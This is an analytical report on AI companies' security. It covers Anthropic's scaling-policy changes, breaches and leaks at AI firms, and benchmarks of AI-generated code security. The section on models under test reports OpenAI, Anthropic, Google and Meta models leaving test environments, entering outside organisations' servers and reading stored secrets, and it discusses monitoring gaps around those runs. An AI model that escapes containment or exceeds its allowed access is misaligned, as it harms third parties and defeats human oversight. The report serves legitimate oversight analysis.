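Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks. Earlier versions required stronger security for more capable models and implied that the company would pause development if it couldn't meet that requirement. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the pause. It also made SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry. SL4 is the level on RAND's security scale meant to stop leading state-sponsored groups.

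In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a critique published by the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic feared falling behind less responsible competitors and losing its ability to do safety research. The old promise was weaker than it looked, because it already contained the exception AI Lab Watch had found for less careful competitors.

The argument is strongest if one company's move to SL4 would only divert the attacker to a competitor. It is weaker when only one company has a dangerous ability, because an attacker who wants that ability can't get it from another company.

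In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz sees a contradiction in the new policy. If the industry needs SL4 to keep the danger low, Anthropic falls short of its own standard when it does less. He calls the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company can change it at any time and judges for itself whether its safety arguments are strong enough.

Williams and Freund accept that competition is a real obstacle, and came to see the new policy more favorably after studying it. They still think Anthropic could have made less demanding promises without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. Such a promise would also provide some of the missing evidence about what AI companies spend on security.

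They also wrote that a company that blames competition should push harder for rules that bind its competitors. Anthropic pushed further for such rules in June, when it proposed that frontier developers be required to test their models for catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, and answer to a government agency with power to act (Anthropic, 2026).

### What other companies publish

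At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish policies for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. Twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have published such policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks. The policies cover information security, but they mostly describe what a company intends to do and reveal little about its current defenses.

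Of the companies whose plans AI Lab Watch reviewed in 2025, xAI published the least. Google DeepMind's policy had one advantage over Anthropic's. It used RAND's levels, so readers could compare its plans with a public list of controls. Any of the companies may have published more since.

Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed with models in the structured way that Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. Much of the evidence used to criticize Anthropic comes from its own publications, so a company that publishes less may look better without being safer.

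### What outsiders can check

Anyone can check whether Anthropic has changed its promises. The company keeps the old wording of its goals in an archive, and by October it had marked four of the five archived goals as completed and one as retired. It also publishes marked-up comparisons of successive versions of its scaling policy, which it revised four times between February and July 2026. These records make it hard for the company to weaken a promise unnoticed, but they can't show whether it did the work.

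According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, outside assessors evaluate the company's cybersecurity measures, and the company makes the resulting documents available. Anthropic also holds a certification for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such certificates can confirm that a company has suitable procedures, but not that its defenses would stop a skilled attacker. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find security vulnerabilities. This tests its defenses more directly, but only on the systems it lets them attack.

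Independent experts with access to confidential evidence can find problems that ordinary readers would miss. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the nonprofit METR, examined Anthropic's claim in February that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. With access to nonpublic material, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version (METR, 2026). The review did not cover the controls that protect the model weights.

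Outsiders must take most of the remaining claims on trust, including how well the ten controls work, how many engineers joined the hardening campaign and how much the isolation prototypes reduced productivity. Anthropic's candor is some reason to trust it. After the summer's cybersecurity incidents, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report improved his opinion of the company, provided that it had not left out the worst.

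Employees are in a better position to judge. All full-time staff can read the unredacted roadmap, and they have an anonymous channel for reporting violations of the scaling policy. Many people could therefore recognize a false claim, although few work closely enough with any one control to know whether it would withstand an attack.

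## What breaches and leaks at AI companies show

Nobody has publicly reported the theft of a frontier AI company's model weights. But attackers, hired researchers and the companies' own models have gained access to other things, including source code, internal messages, login credentials and the servers of unrelated organizations. These incidents offer some evidence on whether the companies skipped cheap protections, as critics suspect, and whether inner defenses hold when outer ones fail, which the companies' case depends on.

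### Keys left in public code

The widest survey comes from Wiz, which sells cloud security tools. Wiz searched GitHub, a code-hosting site, for secrets belonging to the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms. Its *Exposure Report*, published in November 2025, found that roughly 30 companies, or 65% of those with a GitHub presence, had leaked at least one secret that Wiz could verify.

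Wiz looked in places that ordinary scanners miss. It searched the full history of each repository, the logs of automated builds, and copies of repositories that their owners had deleted. It also identified employees and contributors and searched their personal repositories, because people sometimes paste a work key into a private project. It looked for types of keys that many scanners don't recognize, such as those for newer AI services.

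Some of the leaked keys gave broad access. One company, which did not let Wiz name it, leaked a key to about 1,000 private models, and keys belonging to its staff exposed the training data for many of them. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, leaked keys with management rights over its account. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, left a key in plain text in a settings file. LangChain and ElevenLabs fixed the problem promptly, but almost half of Wiz's warnings failed to reach the company or got no reply.

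The 65% is the share of companies where Wiz found leaked keys that an attacker could have used. Wiz did not look for attacks, so the figure is not a breach rate, and a company with one leaked key counts the same as a company with dozens. Most firms on the list are far smaller than the frontier companies, and the list excludes Google and Meta, which are publicly traded. Anthropic was on the list, but Wiz didn't say whether it had leaked anything. Still, leaked keys are among the easiest failures to prevent. One company with 60 public repositories had no leaks, which Wiz took as a sign that good secrets management works.

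### Anthropic's lapses in spring 2026

In late March 2026, security researchers found nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's unpublished files at public web addresses. The files, from the system Anthropic uses to prepare material for publication, included a draft announcement of Mythos Preview, the model it later withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the system made every file public unless someone changed the setting, and human error caused the leak. Anthropic had to confirm that the model existed and brought the announcement forward to April 7.

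At about the same time, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. A security researcher cited by Digital Watch argued that such leaks help foreign rivals catch up faster. The code could help a competitor build a better agent, but it contains no model weights.

The third lapse involved Mythos Preview itself. Tom's Hardware reports that a worker at an Anthropic contractor used their access to the company's services to get into the model's protected environment. The Slop News, a minor site relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that members of an online group devoted to unreleased models guessed where to find the model, got in on the day of the announcement and kept using it. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that anyone had compromised its own systems.

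This lapse is the most serious of the three because restricted access was the main safeguard on the model, and a group of enthusiasts got around the restriction on the first day. But they were using a copy that Anthropic still ran, so the company could cut off their access.

### Break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic

A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the company told its staff and board that April. It did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and appeared to have no government ties. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former program manager at OpenAI, objected that a state such as China could have got in just as easily.

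On July 25, 2026, three researchers from Hacktron took over the accounts of several OpenAI employees. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes Hacktron as a small firm in India. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that the researchers combined a flaw in the third-party software that runs OpenAI's public help forum with another in OpenAI's own login system. One employee's account for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was connected to the company's code, so the researchers could reach an internal repository. They proposed a harmless change to prove they had access, and avoided looking at anything sensitive. The attack took less than 72 hours.

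OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after hearing of it and paid the researchers $6,500. It said the payment covered only the flaw on its own side, not their attack on the forum software, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Take Over OpenAI Staff Accounts* (2026). Claude had found the forum flaw, but the researchers could not build a reliable attack with the version they first used. A newer version produced one overnight. A company that leaves a flaw open because it seems too hard to exploit may therefore have very little time to fix it once a newer model is released.

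Three months later, Cathedral, a security startup, used its AI agents to attack Anthropic under the company's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. In less than 12 hours, the agents found a way in through outside software that Anthropic uses for administration and sales. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) gives the fullest account, drawing on the *Washington Post*, which had reviewed a draft of Cathedral's report.

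Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputed its severity. It said that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The researchers then reached a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including business contacts and basic account records, but no source code, model weights or conversations with Claude. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, quotes the company as saying that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum.

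Cathedral had reasons to make the break-in sound serious. It sells security tools to the US government, and one of its founders reportedly took part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it an equally good reason to play the break-in down. The most useful opinion is from Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding company Cognition, who reviewed the report at the *Washington Post*'s request. He concluded that the problem was real and significant, that every company struggles with outside software connected to its systems, and that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better. An Anthropic employee who resigned the month before had publicly criticized the company's reliance on ordinary commercial software.

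This episode gives each side some support. Anthropic's own software withstood several days of attack, and the separation between business systems and weights seems to have held. But the agents reached discussions of advanced models, and such messages often contain research secrets. *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (Wright, 2026) reports that OpenAI took the episode seriously enough to hire Cathedral in November and more than quadruple its rewards for critical findings.

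The remaining OpenAI case concerns an alleged insider. In October the FBI arrested an engineer at the company, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Yildirim writes that investigators were exploring whether the engineer meant to pass information to the Saudi government. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. Network controls would do little to stop someone from recording a conversation.

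### A poisoned package at OpenAI and Mistral

On May 11, 2026, criminals known as TeamPCP tampered with TanStack, a popular set of free tools for building websites. The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* explains that they took over the project's release process, so the malicious versions came from the usual, trusted source. The same campaign compromised more than 170 packages that day, and its malware spread from a developer's machine to the packages that developer could publish.

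The TanStack supply chain attack infected two OpenAI employees' devices and stole credentials from internal code repositories, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of access to user data or of harm to its production systems, intellectual property or software. As a precaution, OpenAI replaced the certificates that prove its Mac apps are genuine and asked customers to update the apps.

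Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) traces a malware attack that affected the French AI company to one developer's device. The malware published malicious versions of the packages that customers install to call Mistral's models, under the company's name. Each set of packages stayed online for about three hours. Mistral found no effect on its infrastructure.

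TeamPCP then offered to sell what it said were 450 of Mistral's internal repositories, including code for training and running models, for about $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* noted at the time that no public evidence confirmed the files were authentic. GajShield, a security vendor, wrote that Mistral had acknowledged a compromise of its code management system, but not of its research environments. If the files were real, the thieves got research secrets, and Mistral's statement about its infrastructure would be true but omit the most valuable loss.

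### Models under test that reached real systems

The largest known incident was caused by OpenAI's own models, not an outside attacker. In July 2026, models that the company was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

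OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet, which it should not have been able to do. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On July 5 the security team opened an incident, fixed the problems it could see and let testing resume. The people leading that response did not understand the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company connected its models to the break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

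OpenAI also had a monitoring tool that would probably have helped. It used the tool to check its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not during these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. Companies have a good reason to remove customer safeguards when testing what a model can do, but that reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because software can read a model's reasoning without restricting the model.

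The company changed a lot afterward:

- **Isolation:** It is moving code that models write, and other untrusted code, into more isolated environments.
- **Networks:** New controls should prevent one compromised program from opening a path to the internet or to other internal networks.
- **Monitoring:** Any training or evaluation in which a model uses tools must have its reasoning monitored if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.
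- **Response:** For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Clearer rules determine who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

OpenAI also paused some training, moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned training run. Like Anthropic in its hardening campaign earlier in the year, OpenAI gave up research time for security once it saw the danger. Critics object to how the company acted in the weeks before it took these steps.

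Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into three real organizations, the earliest in April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests. Machines that everyone thought were sealed off had been left connected to the internet. The test systems had no connection to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. By September it had disclosed a fourth incident. Meta reported a similar break-in, and Google's Gemini reached three outside systems, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers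 Breached OpenAI* (2026).

These incidents fit the economic argument that companies underspend on security because other people bear the losses. Hugging Face had no say in how carefully OpenAI tested its models, but OpenAI's choice harmed Hugging Face's servers. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defenses and for full details of the attack.

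### Which gaps would have been cheap to close

| Main cause | Incidents | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own setting or publishing mistake | Keys found by Wiz; Anthropic's unpublished files; Claude Code's source | Keys, plans, program code |
| Outside software or a supplier | Cathedral at Anthropic; access to Mythos Preview; TanStack at OpenAI and Mistral | Internal messages, credentials, use of a restricted model |
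| Outside software together with the company's own flaw | Hacktron at OpenAI | Employee accounts, an internal code repository |
| Weak containment or monitoring of tests | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Mainly other organizations' systems |
| Insider (alleged) | Recording device at OpenAI | Not known |
| Not public | OpenAI's messaging system, 2023 | Internal discussions |

None of the documented causes required the resources of a leading state. Several, such as a default setting, a leaked key or an unchecked internet connection, look easy to prevent. But almost any breach looks easy to prevent once its cause is known, so these cases support the critics less than they seem to.

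Suppose a company has 1,000 small security gaps. Each would cost $50,000 to close and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss. Closing a gap prevents an expected loss of only $10,000, so the company is right to leave it open. Across all 1,000 gaps, it should still expect about one such loss, and afterward people will point out that $50,000 would have prevented it.

This defense no longer applies once the company has been warned. If a report raises the chance of a loss from a particular gap to 1 in 10, closing that gap is worth $1 million. OpenAI's missed warnings are therefore better evidence of neglect than Anthropic's misconfigured content system. The missing monitoring is nearly as strong evidence, because OpenAI had already paid to develop it and knew that the models in these tests had fewer safeguards than usual. The TanStack incident is the weakest evidence, because the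 malicious versions came through a channel the victims had reason to trust.

A larger security budget would not have fixed all of these problems. At OpenAI, for example, the people who had seen the early signs were not the ones who decided whether testing could resume.

### No known link to AI-generated code

None of these accounts attributes an incident to AI-generated code. The closest case is ElevenLabs' exposed key, which Wiz connected to "vibe coding", or letting a model write software with little human checking. The key was in a type of file used to connect AI tools to other services, but Wiz did not show that a model had put it there.

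The lack of a known link between breaches and AI-generated code doesn't show that the code is safe, because companies rarely publish the origin of the faulty lines. OpenAI, for example, has not said who or what wrote the login code that Hacktron exploited. Tracing one flaw to a model would also prove little. If AI code were exactly as safe as human code, a company where AI writes 80% of new code would still have about 80% of its new flaws in AI code. Showing that AI code is less safe would require comparing its flaws per line or per change with those of human code.

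AI clearly contributed in other ways. It helped Hacktron and Cathedral carry out their attacks, and models under test caused break-ins with no human attacker. Coding agents also increased what an attacker could reach through a stolen account. Hacktron reached OpenAI's code because an employee had connected Codex to that code, a risk that would exist even if Codex wrote perfect code.

### Comparison with other technology firms

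No published figures allow a fair comparison of breach rates between AI companies and other technology firms. Such a comparison would need the same definition of a breach, the same duty to report it and an adjustment for company size. Wiz had no comparison group, and it began its earlier research by assuming that any company with enough code on GitHub has exposed secrets.

A few cases suggest that other companies share the AI companies' weaknesses. According to Notebookcheck, the TanStack campaign also led to the theft of about 3,800 internal repositories from GitHub, a much larger confirmed loss than OpenAI's. However, one campaign is too small a sample to rank the companies' security, and some of the difference may be luck. The forum flaw that Hacktron used also affected dozens of other major online services.

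An AI company could be about as secure as a typical technology firm and still not be secure enough. A typical firm does not hold a model that it considers too dangerous to release, or run tests in which software tries to break into computer systems.

### Why disclosed incidents undercount

Companies can only disclose what they have noticed. Anthropic did not find its April break-in until late July, and then only because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. The two victims it could reach at first had not noticed anything.

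Companies also delay disclosing some of what they know. OpenAI's 2023 breach became public in July 2024, more than a year after staff heard about it (Morris, 2024, *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI waited weeks to acknowledge another outside site its agents had used without permission. A week after first announcing the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added that the models had used four accounts on four services, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). One account belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, which said its own platform was not compromised.

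Outside reviewers can examine only what a company shows them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the incident but limited them to the events of July 7 to 13. That period excludes the warnings in May and June, for which the main source is OpenAI's own report. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complains that Anthropic did not answer how often its internal models had acted outside their authorized limits in the past year, or whether it had told anyone. Several US states have since begun asking OpenAI for documents.

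Public records probably miss more incidents at some companies than at others, because much of what is known about Anthropic and OpenAI comes from their own reports and bounty programs. A short public list of incidents at another company is therefore weak evidence that it is secure.

### What the absence of stolen weights proves

The lack of any public theft of frontier weights would be reassuring if such a theft were likely to become public. Let p be the chance, before considering the silence, that someone has stolen a frontier model, and d the chance that the public would know by now if it had happened. Given that nobody has reported a theft, the chance that one has occurred is

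p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 20%. If nine in ten thefts would become public, the absence of public reports lowers the estimate to about 2%. If only one in four would, the estimate falls only to about 16%. These figures are invented, but they show that the conclusion depends heavily on how likely a theft is to become public.

Whether the theft of a model becomes public depends on who stole it. Criminals usually want money, and TeamPCP advertised its alleged haul from Mistral within days, so the absence of a public offer to sell a frontier model is fairly good evidence that no criminal group has one. A state would gain more by keeping the theft secret. It could run the model in its own data centers, and the owner would still have the original and might never notice the copy. The lack of public signs is therefore weaker evidence against theft by states, the attackers who most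 worry the critics.

The known break-ins also haven't tested the defenses around the weights very hard. Hacktron stopped as soon as it had proved it could reach OpenAI's code. Cathedral says it deliberately limited what it opened. A malicious intruder would have used the initial access to look for more, and nobody outside the companies knows how far that intruder would have got.

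## Whether AI-generated code is less secure than human-written code

People who discuss insecure AI code often conflate three separate questions: how often it contains vulnerabilities, whether it contains more than human code for the same task, and whether those vulnerabilities reach the software people use. A model that introduces vulnerabilities in half its programs may be no worse than a human programmer, and a company that catches nearly every vulnerability can build secure software even with a poor model.

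The research goes back to two experiments. Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code they got from GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, as Morkonda, Selim and Assal recount in *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026). Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code and were more confident in their code.

### Tests built around common mistakes

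Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, found flaws in every program they tested. They asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini each for three small Python scripts that an office worker might want: one to collect prices from a website, one to send personalized emails and one to sort files. They then had Claude Code check the nine scripts for vulnerabilities, and it reported 45. But their prompt limited it to five per script, and it reached that limit every time, so the total reflects the limit more than the number of flaws in the scripts. Without duplicates, 17 kinds of problem remained. Some were serious, such as path traversal, but one was just unused code.

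Morkonda and colleagues gave 81 Python tasks, each inviting one of 12 common mistakes, to seven older tools, including GPT-4o and Claude 3. They checked the code with CodeQL, a static analysis tool, and had GPT-4o look for six types of flaw that CodeQL could not find. The vast majority of programs from all seven tools contained vulnerabilities of critical or high severity. The researchers rated each type of flaw, not each instance, and 11 of their 12 types count as critical or high, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. The tools did not all make the same mistakes. When asked for a web page that shows an image by name, Gemini wrote code with a path traversal flaw, while IBM's watsonx used a standard function that can't return files from outside the image folder.

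*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested seven models, most of them older or cheaper ones such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 500 security-related tasks each. Their detector flagged flaws in 55.8% of the 3,500 results, ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. To try to prove that the flaws were real, they also used Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a mathematical condition. For 1,055 findings, Z3 found an input that would cause the fault.

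Many of these proofs involve arithmetic that overflows. Suppose a C program needs to store n four-byte numbers, so it reserves 4n bytes of memory. In 32-bit arithmetic, any result of 2^32 or more wraps around and starts again from zero. If n is 2^30 + 1, then 4n is 2^32 + 4, which wraps around to 4. The program reserves four bytes and then tries to write more than a billion numbers there, overwriting the memory that follows.

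Z3 proves that such an n exists, but not that an attacker can choose it. The method lets n take any value, even if another part of the program limits it. This multiplication also would not wrap around on a 64-bit server. Blain and Noiseux did trigger real faults in six of the seven findings they selected for testing. They also founded the company behind the detector, so they benefit if its results look alarming.

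Veracode, which sells code security tools, has tested more than 100 models on 80 code completion tasks that can each lead to a known type of vulnerability. In 2025 the models failed 45% of the time, and Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reports that they were getting better at writing accurate code but not secure code. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) puts the failure rate at 44%. Of the 11 new models, GPT-5.5 failed least often, at 32%, and six failed about half the time. In late October, Fadilpašić's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (2026) reported that Claude and GPT-6 now led the ranking and that progress was slow.

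Veracode averages all the models it has tested over four years, so new ones barely change the result. If 100 older models passed 55% of the tasks and 11 new ones passed 65%, the overall average would rise only to 56%. The closeness of the two averages therefore doesn't show that models have stopped improving. The best scores are more informative, and they have not risen steadily. In October 2025 GPT-5 Mini passed 72% of the tasks, the highest score Veracode (2025) had recorded, but GPT-5.5 passed only 68% the following summer.

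The average pass rate also depends on which flaws the tasks cover. Models passed 83% of the tasks on SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form, and 87% of those on encryption methods. They passed only 15% of the tasks on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as a program in another visitor's browser, and 12% of those on log injection, which lets an attacker forge entries in a program's records.

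### Coding agents on whole projects

Short snippets are a poor test of coding agents, which usually work inside large projects. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested six agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, the researchers removed the faulty code from a project and asked an agent to write it again. The agent filled in a function in one version of the task, wrote whole files in another, and rebuilt a section of the project, typically a few thousand lines long, in the largest. The instructions described what the code should do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

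Depending on the agent, 74% to 91% of the attempts worked, but only 16% to 25% both worked and resisted the attack. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of attempts that did both, 25.1%. Larger tasks made the code less likely to work but no less secure, and agents that took more steps did not write safer code. The agents almost never prevented flaws that depended on an unstated rule, such as which users may see a record.

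These results are more convincing than a scanner's warnings because the tests carried out the attacks. The researchers wrote new tests because a program could pass some of the existing ones just by including the right comments. Each new test covers only the vulnerability its task is based on, so code that passes may still have other flaws.

The tasks are also much harder than ordinary work. Wu and colleagues favored vulnerabilities in large projects whose fixes changed many lines. More importantly, every task is based on a mistake the original developers made, and the researchers kept a security test only if the original code failed it, so those developers would score zero. Because the benchmark leaves out all the code that developers got right the first time, the agents' score of 25% doesn't show whether they are better or worse than people.

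A study by Ilya Kabanov found a similar gap between working and secure code. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Checkmarx, the security company that funded the study, said it had not influenced the conclusions. Kabanov gave 200 tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models. Between 83% and 95% of their answers worked, compared with 44% to 61% for older models, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the security flaw the task was designed to test for.

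*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examined whether the code already in a project affects the security of what an agent adds. It covers some of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In C and C++ projects, every agent wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure than when it was secure. In tests on server-side web code, agents wrote less secure code when the neighboring code was insecure than when they started from nothing, and more secure code when it was secure. One old mistake can therefore lead to many new ones, and a company with well-written software may get safer code from the same agent than a company with careless software.

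### Why the rates differ so much

Most programming is very different from these tests. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), three older models wrote ordinary functions, the small building blocks of a program. A scanner flagged 6% to 20% of the functions, depending on the model and programming language.

| Study | Models | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
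|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Hastings | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini | Claude Code reported a flaw | 100% |
| Blain and Noiseux | Seven, including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 | A detector flagged the code | 56% |
| Veracode | More than 100, including GPT-5.5 | The code contained a known type of flaw | 44% |
| Kabanov, reported by Lagonsin | Four, including Claude Opus 4.8 | The code did not work or had the intended flaw | 64–76% |
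| Wu and colleagues | Six, including Claude Fable 5 | The code did not work or an attack succeeded | 75–84% |
| Improta and colleagues | Three older models | A scanner flagged an ordinary function | 6–20% |

The choice of tasks probably explains most of the spread. A test in which every task invites a mistake measures only how often models make it when they have the chance. If one in ten of a company's tasks offered that chance, and its model then made the mistake 44% of the time, only about 4% of the tasks would produce a flaw. The rates from Kabanov and from Wu and colleagues are also high partly because they include code that didn't work.

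Prompts also affect how secure the generated code is. Veracode (2026) notes that its 44% failure rate applies when models receive no guidance on security. That fairly represents what a hurried user gets, but is less representative of a company that gives its agents standing instructions. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities*, a general instruction to follow good security practice substantially improved the code that three recent agents wrote from scratch. Blain and Noiseux found an improvement of only four percentage points with older models.

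Static analysis adds its own errors. Suppose 2% of functions have a real flaw, and a scanner catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe functions. It will flag about 6.5% of all functions, and only about a quarter of its warnings will be correct. Scanners also miss real flaws. When Blain and Noiseux ran six common tools on a smaller set of programs, the tools together caught only two of the 90 flaws that Z3 had proved. The six included CodeQL, which Morkonda and colleagues used, and Semgrep, which Improta and colleagues used. A scanner's count can therefore be too high for some types of flaw and too low for others.

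A snippet can also look unsafe even though the rest of the program would protect it. Many web frameworks, for example, automatically escape text that visitors enter, so code that fails a test for cross-site scripting may be harmless in a real application. Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026) reviewed 24 studies in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* and found the evidence fragmented. Results varied with the prompt, the task and the developer's expertise, and some studies found improvements in quality while others found new risks.

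### Human and AI code for the same task

Most of these studies have no human baseline, so they can't show that AI-generated code is less secure than human code. Some early experiments did involve people, but secondhand accounts of them are hard to rely on. For example, Sandoval and colleagues compared programmers with and without an AI assistant, and three other papers describe the results differently. Morkonda and colleagues report that the two groups' code was about equally secure, while Blain and Noiseux report that users who accepted suggestions without review did worse. Schreiber and Tippe (2025) report in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that the AI users did better.

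Improta and colleagues made a far larger comparison, using 787,562 human-written functions from open-source projects. They had an OpenAI model, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder each write a version of every function from its written description, then scanned the human and AI versions with Semgrep. The table shows the share of functions with at least one security warning.

| Language | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
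|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The models did worse than people in Java and, apart from Qwen, clearly worse in Python. Results in C were mixed. Qwen's low rate there is partly misleading, because 16% of its C functions were empty or invalid and the scanner can't find flaws in code it can't read. But human C code had the most high-severity warnings, 13,565 compared with 5,941 to 11,491 for the models. C makes programmers manage memory by hand, and half the warnings about human code were for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. All three models produced fewer of these.

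The AI models produced more of some other flaws. In Python, the OpenAI model's code had six times as many warnings as human code for command injection, which lets an attacker's text run as a command on the server. In Java, path traversal depended more on which model wrote the code than on whether a model or a person did: it appeared 14 times in the human code, 2,886 times in the OpenAI model's code, and four times in Qwen's.

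The comparison changes if it takes length into account. The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones. Dividing the warnings by the approximate number of lines gives these rates:

| Language | Human warnings per 1,000 lines | AI warnings per 1,000 lines (average of three models) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 7 | 20 |
| Java | 4 | 25 |
| C | 8 | 14 |

By this measure, the models did worse even in C, where they had fewer warnings in total. Neither measure is entirely fair. Counting by function favors incomplete code, and Improta and colleagues think the models often omitted error handling and input checks. Counting by line penalizes code that does the same job in fewer lines. The researchers couldn't test whether the AI functions worked, so it is unclear how much of the code was shorter because it was more efficient.

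The setup probably also favored people because the human functions came from published projects, where other developers may already have found and fixed mistakes. The models wrote first drafts from a description, without seeing the rest of the project. A fairer test would compare human and AI code that had been through the same amount of review.

Improta and colleagues also tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 of the hardest tasks. The scanner flagged 30.2% of Claude's functions and 22.7% of the human ones. Most of the difference came from Python, where the rates were 28.0% and 15.5%. In C the rates were 46.5% and 40.0%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance, and in Java the difference was small enough to be chance. Claude's code had clearly more high-severity flaws than the human code only in Python. Claude's functions were also nearly as long as the human ones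 in Python and Java, so omitted code is a less likely explanation for its results.

The choice of tasks made Claude look worse than it would on ordinary work. The researchers picked tasks on which at least two of the older models repeatedly made the same kinds of mistake, but they didn't require that people had trouble with them too. The comparison therefore suggests that newer models still tend to make some of the older models' mistakes, especially in Python, but it can't show how large the gap is across everyday programming.

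### Flaws in published software

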